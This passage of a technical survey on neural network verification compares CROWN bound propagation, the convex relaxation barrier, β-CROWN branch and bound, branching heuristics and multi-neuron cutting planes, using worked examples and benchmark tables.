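One solution of the linear program has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. Both pre-activations are 1 there, so both real outputs are 1. The triangle allows an output of 1.5 because the point $(1, 1.5)$ is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, $(2, 2)$ with weight three quarters and $(-2, 0)$ with weight one quarter. But no single average over inputs gives both neurons an output of 1.5, because neuron 1 reaches 2 only at the corner $(1, 1)$ of the input square, where $z_2$ is 0,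 and neuron 2 reaches 2 only at $(1, -1)$, where $z_1$ is 0.

Salman and colleagues trace this kind of error to the region over which a verifier relaxes a layer. Here the intervals describe the square where $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$ are at most 2, but the inputs only produce values in the diamond where $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, which has half the area. The linear program contains the equations that tie $z_1$ and $z_2$ to the inputs, so it excludes the corner where both equal 2, but the heights of the upper lines still come from the square.

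The same thing happens at the input when the allowed region is a Euclidean ball, because CROWN computes its lines over the box around the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that with $n$ inputs this can make a linear relaxation looser by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$. In an example close to property B, $-\max(x_1, 0) - \max(x_2, 0)$ over the unit disc, the factor is $\sqrt{2}$.

The signs of the coefficients explain why B has this error and A doesn't. With one hidden layer and no negative coefficient on an unstable neuron, $f$ is convex, and the linear program minimises it exactly. In a deep network, most neurons feed several later ones, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, so an exact minimum is seldom guaranteed.

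### Wide intervals and frozen linear programs

The upper line stands furthest above the ReLU at $z = 0$, where its height is

$$\frac{|l|\,u}{|l| + u}.$$

Doubling both ends of the interval doubles this height. Higher lines in one layer widen the intervals of the next, so the error can compound with depth.

A badly chosen slope can start the process. For example, the margin $h_1 + h_2 - \max(h_1 + h_2,\, 0) + 1$ on the same input square is always 1, because $h_1 + h_2$ is never negative. As before, CROWN's tie rule gives $s = h_1 + h_2$ the interval $[-2, 3]$, so the second ReLU takes the upper line $0.6\,(s + 2)$. The linear program then minimises $0.4\,s - 0.2$. The minimum is $-0.2$, at $s = 0$, so the program fails to prove the property even with a full triangle at every neuron. With the tuned interval, $[0, 3]$, the terms $s$ and $\max(s,\, 0)$ cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

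The linear program cannot make this correction because it treats $l$ and $u$ as constants. Verifiers usually estimated these constants roughly because there are so many. Xu and colleagues note that most linear programs in complete verifiers used intervals from untuned linear bounds or something weaker.

Wang and colleagues measured the consequences on 200 images per network. The table shows the share of images certified and the average time for two adversarially trained classifiers, meaning they were trained on inputs that an attack had altered to cause mistakes.

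| Method | Digits | Seconds | Colour photographs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 | 21.5% | 0.5 |
| Linear program, CROWN's intervals | 3.5% | 22 | 21.5% | 941 |
| CROWN, tuned slopes and intervals | 14.0% | 2.7 | 21.5% | 5.5 |
| Linear program, tuned intervals | 14.0% | 40 | 21.5% | 977 |
| No counterexample found by attack | 76.5% | | 65.0% | |

On the digits, tuning certified four times as many images as the linear program with frozen intervals, in about an eighth of the time. A linear program built on the tuned intervals added nothing. On the photographs, neither better slopes nor better intervals certified any more images, and both left a large gap between the certified results and the attack results.

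Tuning also has a limit. α-CROWN can beat a linear program that uses poor intervals, but not one whose intervals also come from linear programs. Suppose the verifier works forward through the network and solves a linear program for each end of every interval, using the intervals it has already found. Each interval is then at least as narrow as α-CROWN's, because the best slopes only match a linear program built on the same earlier intervals. A narrower interval gives a smaller triangle inside the old one, so the final bound is at least as tight as well.

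### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call this ceiling the convex relaxation barrier. Their framework covers any method that replaces each activation, over a box of intermediate bounds, with a convex function below and a concave function above. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly are all such methods, and none can give a tighter bound than using the best pair of functions for every neuron. For a ReLU, the best pair forms the triangle relaxation.

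Some verifiers work on the dual problem. They drop the equations that connect the layers and penalise violations of them in the objective, weighted by multipliers. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. One version applies this to the original network with no relaxation, but Salman and colleagues prove that its best bound equals the triangle relaxation's, so the barrier still applies. The minimisation splits into a small problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function of $z$ and $h$ over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it, and that region is the triangle. The proof also covers sigmoid, tanh and other activations, provided that no two outputs of a layer share an input.

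The proof shows that a ceiling exists, and Salman and colleagues computed it on real networks to find out how low it is. The optimal method, which they call LP-ALL, solves linear programs for every intermediate bound and then for the margin. They compared it with LP-GREEDY, a fast algorithm that gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and with LP-LAST, which takes its intervals from LP-GREEDY and solves a linear program only for the margin.

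LP-ALL is far too slow for everyday use. For a network of 10,000 neurons, it solves about 10,000 linear programs per image. At ten seconds per program, ten images would take one machine around 11 days. The whole study solved about 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

The first experiment measured robust error on handwritten digits, meaning the share of test images that the network gets wrong or that some allowed change could make it get wrong. An attack bounds this share from below, and a verifier bounds it from above by counting the images it cannot certify. A mixed-integer program gives the exact value if it finishes within an hour per problem, and otherwise a range. These results are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, in percent:

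| Training | Radius | Attack | Integer program | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1 | 10.2 to 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Verifiable | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Verifiable | 0.3 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

Verifiable training here means minimising a loss computed from the relaxed bound. In the adversarial row, the optimal relaxation (LP-ALL) lowers the upper bound on robust error by about 10 percentage points, but the true robust error is at most 34.4 percent. LP-ALL therefore fails to certify at least 27 percent of the test images even though the network is robust on them.

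The last row doesn't fit that pattern, because LP-ALL removes nearly all of LP-GREEDY's error. Salman and colleagues give this result little weight because the network misclassifies 39 percent of unaltered images. Still, the result shows that the triangle relaxation can be almost exact on some networks, and that the greedy choice of lines can then cause most of the looseness.

The second experiment searched for the largest radius each method could certify and the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The table gives averages over ten digit images, in thousandths of the pixel range.

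| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 73.4 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 155.2 |
| Small convolutional | Verifiable | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | Adversarial | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| 9 hidden layers of 100 | Adversarial | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 94.6 |
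| 9 hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 |

The first row gives a rough breakdown of the error. LP-GREEDY's radius is 37.7 below the attack's. Solving the final linear program exactly closes 1.3 of that gap, and optimal intervals close another 2.6, leaving about 90 percent. The attack may overestimate the true radius, which would account for some of the remainder. The rest comes from relaxing neurons one at a time.

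Each search with LP-LAST or LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5 percent of the LP-GREEDY radius, so radii listed as identical in those two columns may differ slightly. LP-GREEDY is a weaker baseline than CROWN, so the possible improvement over CROWN is probably smaller than the improvement over LP-GREEDY shown in the table.

Salman and colleagues concluded that faster or better relaxations of single neurons would not lead to tight verification. Later work has mostly accepted this. *(DNN)^2* (2026) still says that linear relaxations trade tightness for tractability and leave some queries undecided even when the network is safe.

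### Radius, size and training

If the inputs of property B range between $-r$ and $r$, the true minimum is $2.5 - 2r$ and CROWN's bound is $2.5 - 3r$, so the gap equals the radius $r$. The property holds up to $r = 1.25$, but CROWN proves it only up to about 0.83.

Both neurons are unstable there at every radius, because the centre of the square lies exactly where they change phase. For a typical neuron the gap opens later. Suppose its pre-activation is $c$ at the nominal input and can move by at most $\rho$ in either direction. The neuron is stable, and adds no error, until $\rho$ exceeds $|c|$. After that the greatest height of its upper line above the ReLU is

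$$\frac{\rho^2 - c^2}{2\rho}.$$

A larger radius thus makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each of them. On the network with ordinary training, the share of images that LP-ALL certified fell from 74 percent at radius 0.02 to 34 percent at 0.03 and 2 percent at 0.05. The attack still failed on 47 percent of images at 0.05.

The bounds tend to be looser in deeper networks, where errors compound over more layers, and in wider ones, which have more unstable neurons. In adversarially trained networks, the attack's radius was 1.9 times LP-ALL's for two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 3.7 times for nine such layers and 4.5 times for nine layers of 500. But doubling the number of convolutional layers in another adversarially trained network left the ratio at about 1.7, and on colour photographs the gap did not rise steadily with width. Training does not create the problem, because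 Salman and colleagues also found median gaps of 49 to 75 percent between LP-ALL and the attack on digit networks with random weights.

Verifiable training can reduce the gap because its loss includes the relaxation error. A network can lower that loss by keeping pre-activations away from zero, so that fewer neurons are unstable, or by giving the unstable neurons small weights. The small convolutional network for digits had a median gap of 26 percent after verifiable training and 61 percent after ordinary training. For photographs, the medians were 43 and 44 percent, so there was almost no benefit, possibly because the search on photographs reached radii about 2.5 times the training radius, compared with 1.6 times for digits, and the training rewards tight bounds only at its own radius.

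### What lies outside the barrier

A loose bound matters only when the margin is small. If the constant in property B were 3 instead of 2.5, CROWN would prove the property at the root, even with the same gap of 1. Salman and colleagues accordingly say the barrier may be a problem for some applications but not for others.

The result also applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately and solve the problem without splitting it into subproblems. It does not cover semidefinite relaxations or cutting planes that involve several neurons, though *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* notes that computing multi-neuron constraints adds significantly to the running time.

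Branch and bound is also not limited by this barrier, even when it uses CROWN at every node. Each subproblem still has its own barrier, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but splitting a neuron replaces its triangle relaxation with an exact line.

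## The case for cheap bounds and many subproblems

Splitting an unstable neuron removes its relaxation error completely, which no convex relaxation can do. The argument for bounds that are quick to compute is that splitting will remove the error anyway, so the bound at a node only has to show whether the node needs further splitting.

A tighter bound helps only at a node where it reaches zero and the faster, looser bound does not. If both reach zero, the extra computation changes nothing, and if neither does, the search has to split the node anyway. On this view, a verifier should bound as many nodes as it can, using a method that a graphics processor can run in bulk. CROWN is such a method, but its original version had a defect that made it poorly suited to branch and bound.

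### How β-CROWN uses a split

When the search splits a neuron, CROWN can replace the neuron's two lines with the exact one, $h = z$ or $h = 0$. But the constraint $z \ge 0$ also rules out some inputs, and CROWN doesn't account for this because the formula at the end of the backward pass works only for simple shapes such as boxes and balls. In the small network, $z_1 \ge 0$ leaves a triangle on one side of a diagonal, but CROWN still minimises over the full square, including inputs that belong to the other node.

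The smallest example is to minimise $x$ over $[-1, 1]$ subject to $x \ge 0$. The answer is 0, but a method that ignores the constraint gives $-1$. In β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the constraint from the objective:

$$x \;\ge\; x - \beta x = (1 - \beta)\,x \qquad \text{whenever } x \ge 0 \text{ and } \beta \ge 0.$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the full interval is $-|1 - \beta|$. This is $-1$ with $\beta = 0$, as before, and 0 with $\beta = 1$, which is exact. With $\beta = 3$ it is $-2$, which is looser than with $\beta = 0$ but still correct. Every $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid lower bound. Wherever the constraint holds, $\beta x$ is non-negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the objective. Minimising over the full interval instead of the allowed half cannot raise the result either.

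In a network, the same term enters during the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached a layer's pre-activations, and $z_j$ has coefficient $a_j$. If neuron $j$ is fixed as active at the node, β-CROWN changes that coefficient to $a_j - \beta_j$. If it is fixed as inactive, $h_j = 0$, so the coefficient would be 0, but β-CROWN makes it $+\beta_j$ because $z_j$ is at most 0. The pass then continues to the input. With β fixed, β-CROWN's computation grows with network size just as CROWN's does. Wang and colleagues describe the change to an existing CROWN program as small.

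The verifier tunes the slopes α and the multipliers β together:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1,\; \beta \ge 0} \; \min_{x \in C} \; \bigl( w(\alpha, \beta) \cdot x + d(\alpha, \beta) \bigr).$$

Wang and colleagues take 20 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, with an initial step size of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β. After each step, they reset any negative β to 0. When they switched the two kinds of tuning on and off, tuning β affected running time more than tuning α.

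Property A shows the effect in the small network. In the node where both neurons are active, $f_A = x_1$, and plain CROWN gives $-1$. With multipliers for $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$, the linear function becomes

$$x_1 - \beta_1 (x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2 (x_1 - x_2) = (1 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)\,x_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,x_2.$$

Setting both multipliers to 0.5 makes this 0 everywhere, which closes the node. The same values also close the other three phase combinations.

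With multipliers, the verifier can also detect contradictory splits. Suppose the constraint in the one-line example were $x \ge 2$, which no point of $[-1, 1]$ satisfies. The bound becomes $2\beta - |1 - \beta|$, which reaches zero at $\beta = 1/3$ and grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. The verifier discards such a node like any other whose bound is non-negative. CROWN without β cannot detect these nodes, so the earlier verifier of Xu and colleagues needed a linear programming solver to guarantee completeness.

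β-CROWN needs no such solver. Once every unstable neuron in a node has a phase, the problem is linear and the best β gives its exact minimum, so branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. In practice, Wang and colleagues say, the search usually finishes or runs out of time before it reaches such nodes.

### Property B in five nodes

CROWN's bound on property B at the root is $-0.5$, and no choice of slopes improves it. The verifier can split neuron 1 first and keep the root's intervals, $[-2, 2]$ for both neurons, as β-CROWN does to save time.

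| Node | Linear lower bound on $f_B$ | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| root | $0.5 - x_1$ | $-0.5$ |
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $1.5 - 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | $0.5$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | $-0.5$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | $0.5$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \ge 0$ | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | $0.5$ |

In the second row, $h_1$ is 0 and only neuron 2 keeps its upper line, so the bound is tight enough to close the node. In the third row, $h_1 = z_1$, but the upper line of neuron 2 still allows $h_2 = 1$ at the corner $(1, 1)$, where the true value is 0. Splitting neuron 2 in this node removes the remaining error. Every multiplier β can stay at 0 in this tree because each minimum occurs at an input that already satisfies the node's constraints.

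The two splits removed an error that no relaxation of single neurons could remove. Interval arithmetic also needed five nodes, although its root bound was lower than CROWN's by 1. CROWN's tighter root bound did not reduce the number of nodes because it was still negative. If the constant in $f_B$ were 3, CROWN would finish at the root, but interval arithmetic would still need all five nodes.

### Thousands of nodes at once

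β-CROWN processes the tree in batches. The verifier takes up to $n$ unfinished nodes, picks a neuron to split in each, and bounds all the children together on the GPU. The lowest bound among the unfinished nodes is always a valid bound for the whole problem, so a user who stops the search early still gets something for the time spent.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three small convolutional classifiers of colour photographs (Base, Wide and Deep), with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. They used one Nvidia RTX 3090 card, one processor core and batches of 1,024 nodes. The table compares three bounding methods, all using the BaBSR rule to choose splits. A branch is one subproblem, and the figures are averages.

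| Network | Bound at each node | Seconds | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Linear program | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | Tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | 382 | 12,005 | 7% |
| Base | β-CROWN | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| Wide | Linear program | 2,871 | 813 | 49% |
| Wide | Tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | 166 | 2,233 | 3% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 118 | 217,691 | 3% |
| Deep | Linear program | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
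| Deep | Tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | 190 | 2,492 | 2% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 6 | 205 | 0% |

The figures for the other two methods come from their own developers, on other machines, so small differences mean little, but the difference from linear programming is large. On Base, β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as linear programming in a tenth of the time, or roughly 0.44 milliseconds per branch against 2.3 seconds.

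The middle rows test the argument more directly, because that method also ran on a GPU but used a stronger relaxation. On Base, it needed about one fortieth as many branches as β-CROWN and still took longer, but it timed out on only one more property in a hundred. If each timeout counts as a full hour, timeouts account for 216 of the 226 seconds β-CROWN averaged. The properties β-CROWN solved took about 11 seconds each, against about 140 for the method with the stronger relaxation. β-CROWN's faster bounds saved much time on properties that both methods could solve, but added few to the number solved.

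The GPU explains only part of the speed. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with a better branching rule on a single processor core, where it averaged 249 seconds on Base, twice its time on the GPU but about a tenth of the time linear programs took.

Splitting also certified far more images than any single relaxation had. On the adversarially trained digit and photograph classifiers, linear programs with tuned intervals certified 14 and 21.5 percent of images, respectively. β-CROWN certified 70.5 and 46.5 percent, taking 21 and 32 seconds per image. The digit result is close to the upper limit set by the attack, but the photograph result is well below its limit. A semidefinite verifier had certified 43.4 and 32.8 percent, taking more than 20 hours per image. PRIMA, which uses constraints on several neurons at once, certified 44.5 and 38.0 percent.

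### Choosing the neuron to split

With half a million branches per property, the rule that chooses splits has to be quick. BaBSR, the rule of Bunel and colleagues, uses quantities from a backward pass to estimate how far the lower bound would rise after splitting each unstable neuron, and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. The estimates are rough, but computing them takes almost no time compared with bounding both children of every candidate split.

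Filtered smart branching (FSB), as described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), uses a little more computation. It shortlists candidates with a quick score, bounds the children of each with a fast method, and chooses the best. With β-CROWN, changing from BaBSR to FSB reduced the average number of branches on Base from 509,609 to 208,018, halved both the time and the timeouts, and left 3% of properties unsolved. On Deep, it reduced the average from 205 branches to 41 but saved only 0.4 seconds, probably because a GPU bounds 200 nodes almost as quickly as 40.

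*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extends the trial splits to two levels. A neuron that looks good after one split may lead to poor choices at the next, and a mistake near the root affects everything below it. The method therefore looks two levels ahead only for the first few splits and then returns to a cheaper rule. It also favours balanced splits. In one version, a split that fixes the phases of $a$ other neurons in one child and $b$ in the other scores

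$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

Fixing 9 in one child and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while fixing 5 in each scores about 2.3. The even split is better because the search has to finish both children.

In α,β-CROWN, using lookahead for the first five rounds of splitting made proofs that needed branch and bound 15 to 24 percent faster on average than FSB, depending on the network. It solved one more problem on each of two networks and no more on the other four. The gains were larger in Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex that runs on CPUs. On one benchmark, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47. The trial splits take a fixed amount of time, so one easy problem slowed from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while a hard one sped up from 538 seconds to 66.

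Trial splits can also determine the phases of other neurons. If a neuron is active in both children, it must be active in the parent, so the verifier can fix its phase without splitting on it. Marabou does this, which saved 33 seconds per solved problem on one benchmark.

Another approach looks at where the proof failed. CROWN's linear bound is lowest at some corner $x^*$ of the input box. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, evaluate the real network at that corner. If the margin is negative there, they have a counterexample. If not, the relaxation must be wrong at $x^*$, and they look for the neuron most to blame. The score of neuron $j$ is

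$$|a_j| \times \bigl(\text{height of the upper line} - \text{ReLU}\bigr) \quad \text{at } x^*,$$

for neurons with a negative coefficient. All others score zero, because they use the lower line, which α can already adjust.

At the root of property B, the bound $0.5 - x_1$ is lowest along the edge $x_1 = 1$, and the tie-breaking rule selects the corner $(1, -1)$, where $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 2$. The upper line of neuron 1 is too high by 1 there and that of neuron 2 is exact, so the method splits neuron 1. The real margin at this corner is 0.5 and the relaxed margin is $-0.5$, so neuron 1 accounts for the whole difference. A rule based on interval width could not distinguish between the two neurons.

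Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and ran it on an RTX 4090. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time in seconds.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, branches | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Deep, seconds | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Wide, branches | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| Wide, seconds | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
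| Base, branches | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| Base, seconds | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |

A few hard properties produced nearly all of the fall from 1,699 to 8, since the medians are 1 and 0. On Wide, a few hard properties had the opposite effect. FSB had the smallest trees on all three networks and the lowest mean time on two. The result on which errors to count is more convincing. When Li and colleagues also scored neurons that use the lower line, the average on Base rose from 578 branches to 43,855 over the properties that both versions solved, which suggests that splits are most useful where tuning cannot help.

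A search can also skip nodes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found that the bound rises from a node to its child in 97 to nearly 100 percent of cases, depending on the network. They estimate how fast it rises and split several neurons at once to jump to the depth where it should reach zero. If the root's bound is $-2$ and the bound four splits down is $-1$, the next attempt is at depth 8. The siblings along the way still need their own proofs. Over 500 problems on a machine with eight processor cores, this took 17 to 29 percent less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, though individual problems took up to 17 percent longer.

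The order in which branch and bound visits nodes matters mainly when the property is false, since a single counterexample ends the search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) present Oliva in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. It first visits the nodes that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by their depth and how negative their bounds are. Oliva ran up to 80 times faster than existing verifiers, with the largest gains on false properties. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, Oliva found 44 counterexamples, compared with 7 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 284 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

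### Exponential growth

The main objection to this argument is that a tree can double in size with every level. At 0.44 milliseconds per branch, an hour allows about 8 million branches, which fill a complete binary tree to a depth of about 22, while the Wide network has 6,244 ReLUs that could be split. At 2.3 seconds per branch, linear programs would fill about 10 levels in the same time. A speedup of more than 5,000 times therefore adds only about 12 levels, and a GPU twice as fast would add one more.

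The averages on Base show how much a few very large trees can add to the runtime. With FSB, β-CROWN solved 97 properties in about 10 seconds each. The other three used the full hour and account for 108 of the 118 seconds in the average.

Every complete verifier has an exponential worst case because the problem is NP-hard, and a tighter relaxation only slows the growth. A bound that takes a thousand times as long to compute has to save about ten levels of a full tree to match the total running time of the faster bound. Most trees stay far from the worst case, because the search stops splitting wherever the bound is non-negative. β-CROWN solved more than 90 percent of the properties on each of the three networks within 10 seconds, and the median trees reported by Li and colleagues had at most 52 branches.

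This is a good answer for properties with a comfortable margin. It is weaker for the few that time out, because faster hardware lets the search go deeper only one level at a time, while a tighter bound might remove many levels. In 2021 Wang and colleagues acknowledged that branch-and-bound verifiers, including theirs, were limited to relatively small networks. Such verifiers have since handled larger ones. In the lookahead experiments, α,β-CROWN with FSB solved 129 of 200 problems on a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, within six minutes each, and 116 of those were proofs that needed the search.

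Larger networks also require smaller batches. On the same 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 nodes for small classifiers, but only 10 for a larger convolutional network and 8 for a residual network. Even so, β-CROWN certified 51.6 percent of images on the larger convolutional network, where the attack showed that at most 55.0 percent could be certified, and 24.8 percent on the residual network, which matched the attack's upper bound.

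Wang and colleagues sometimes used tighter bounds that took longer to compute. On four small fully connected digit classifiers, they spent 80 percent of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened the intermediate bounds before the search began, and found that this helped. β-CROWN then certified between 62 and 77 percent of the images. A further 13 to 20 percent were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

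## The case for constraints that join several neurons

Branch and bound needs five nodes for property B because the triangle relaxation lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ both reach 1.5. One more linear inequality rules this out at the root. The sum of two ReLUs is the largest of four terms, one for each combination of phases:

$$h_1 + h_2 = \max(0,\; z_1,\; z_2,\; z_1 + z_2).$$

None of these terms exceeds 2 on the input square, the last because $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$. So $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ for every allowed input, and $f_B \ge 2.5 - 2 = 0.5$, which is the exact minimum. This single cutting plane, or cut, makes the four nodes below the root unnecessary.

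A linear programming solver can take the cut as one more constraint. Bound propagation can take it too, in the same way that β-CROWN takes a split. Since $h_1 + h_2 - 2$ is never positive, adding a non-negative multiple of it to the margin gives a valid lower bound:

$$f_B \;\ge\; 2.5 - h_1 - h_2 + \gamma\,(h_1 + h_2 - 2) = 2.5 - 2\gamma - (1 - \gamma)(h_1 + h_2).$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the problem is unchanged, and CROWN's bound is $-0.5$. As $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1, the bound increases as $\gamma - 0.5$. At $\gamma = 1$ both ReLUs disappear from the expression and the bound is 0.5. Above 1 the coefficients turn positive and the best bound decreases as $2.5 - 2\gamma$. Any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.25 proves the property, so gradient ascent doesn't have to be precise.

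A split helps only in the nodes below it, while a cut found at the root helps in every node of the tree. Good cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons.

### Small groups, and single neurons with many inputs

The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer is the convex hull of all the pairs of pre-activations and outputs that the layer can produce. Computing it takes time exponential in the number of neurons. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, approximate the hull for small overlapping groups instead, usually of three to five neurons:

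1. Divide the layer into sets, and choose groups within each set that share only a limited number of neurons.
2. Enclose the pre-activations that a group can reach by bounding every sum and difference of them. For $k$ neurons this takes $3^k - 1$ inequalities, which is 8 for a pair and 242 for a group of five.
3. Divide the enclosed region where each neuron changes phase. Every ReLU is linear on each piece. Join the pieces into one convex region with an approximate hull algorithm that runs in polynomial time.
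4. Add the inequalities from all groups to a linear program.

For neurons 1 and 2, the eight inequalities in step 2 describe exactly the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. Each quadrant of the diamond corresponds to one combination of phases. The convex hull of the outputs is the triangle defined by $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, and the last of these inequalities is the missing cut.

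An earlier method computed the hull of every group exactly, which limited how many groups it could process. PRIMA can process up to a hundred times as many, and Müller and colleagues report that it verifies up to 14 percent more images on ReLU networks than previous work. They also verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons in a few minutes.

Anderson and colleagues started instead from the mixed-integer formulation. Each of their inequalities includes only one neuron's output, but it uses that neuron's inputs separately rather than only their weighted sum. For neuron 1, $x_1 \le 1$ gives $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$, and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $h_1 \le 1 + x_1$. CROWN's upper line, $h_1 \le 1 + (x_1 + x_2)/2$, is the average of these two bounds, so it is weaker than the pair. The same reasoning gives $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ for neuron 2. Adding this to $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \le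 2$, so this family also proves property B at the root.

A neuron with $n$ inputs has up to $2^n$ such inequalities, one for each subset of its inputs. De Palma, Behl and colleagues therefore keep only a small active set at a time and solve the dual problem on a GPU. This is the GPU method that needed far fewer branches than β-CROWN on the Base network but took longer. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, note that neither these inequalities nor PRIMA's constraints are always tighter in theory, but PRIMA's have given better results in practice.

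### Joint constraints at every node

PRIMA alone is incomplete, and it relies on a linear programming solver. Ferrari and colleagues put its constraints inside a complete verifier, MN-BaB, which runs on a GPU. At each ReLU layer, the backward pass adds multiples of the joint constraints, replaces the ReLU outputs with their usual linear bounds, and then adds multiples of any split constraints. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers and the bounds' slopes together.

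MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose splits. A joint constraint with a positive multiplier tightens the bound, so MN-BaB scores each neuron by its total weight in such constraints. It then divides the score by the estimated amount of computation needed for the new bounds. A split in an early layer needs more computation because MN-BaB has to recompute the intervals of all later layers.

The table shows the share of images certified on four classifiers of colour photographs, with average seconds per image in brackets. ERAN combines PRIMA with a partial integer program. The last column shows the share of images on which an attack failed, which is the upper limit on the share any verifier can certify. The residual networks (ResNet) have skip connections, and the results for each cover only 100 images.

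| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig | 48.2% (128) | 50.3% (55) | 51.5% (37) | 55.0% |
| ResNet6-B, strongly regularised | 66% (49) | 67% (106) | 67% (38) | 71% |
| ResNet6-A, weakly regularised | 45% (115) | 52% (263) | 55% (171) | 75% |
| ResNet8-A | 11% (363) | 18% (497) | 23% (371) | 70% |

The largest relative gain was 28 percent on ResNet8-A, or five more images. On two older digit classifiers, ERAN certified every image on which the attack had failed, and the branch and bound verifiers did slightly worse. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that those networks had become too easy to serve as benchmarks.

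Their ablation on ResNet6-A tests the joint constraints and the new branching rule separately. With the BaBSR branching rule and no joint constraints, the verifier certified 42 images and averaged 247 seconds per image. Adding the constraints raised the total to 47 images and lowered the average to 213 seconds. The number of subproblems fell far more, by two to three orders of magnitude, so each one must have taken much longer to bound. Images that timed out add the same time to both averages, which hides some of the saving. The new branching rule then raised the total to 55, which is more than half of the overall gain, although the rule needs the constraints' multipliers to work.

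The advantage did not hold on every benchmark. In a later comparison on a classifier called CNN-A-Mix, MN-BaB certified 35.0 percent of images in an average of 140 seconds, while β-CROWN certified 41.5 percent in 50 seconds.

### Cuts from an integer programming solver

That comparison comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. They noticed that general-purpose integer programming solvers could settle some problems on which the fastest verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. These solvers generate many cuts before they start to branch, but solving the resulting linear programs is slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the cuts and replaced linear programming with bound propagation, in a method they call GCP-CROWN.

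A general cut can involve neurons from any layer, including the variables $a_j$ that equal 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one in the integer program:

$$\sum_j \bigl( H_j z_j + G_j h_j + Q_j a_j \bigr) \;\le\; d.$$

The cut in property B has $G_1 = G_2 = 1$, $d = 2$ and all other coefficients equal to zero. The split constraint $z_j \le 0$ also has this form, with $H_j = 1$ and $d = 0$.

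The terms in $z_j$ and $h_j$ are easy to include. With a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$, the backward pass adds $\gamma H_j$ to the coefficient of $z_j$, adds $\gamma G_j$ to the coefficient of $h_j$, and subtracts $\gamma d$ from the constant. The terms in $a_j$ are harder, because CROWN has no $a_j$ variables. The rule for them comes from the dual of the linear program.

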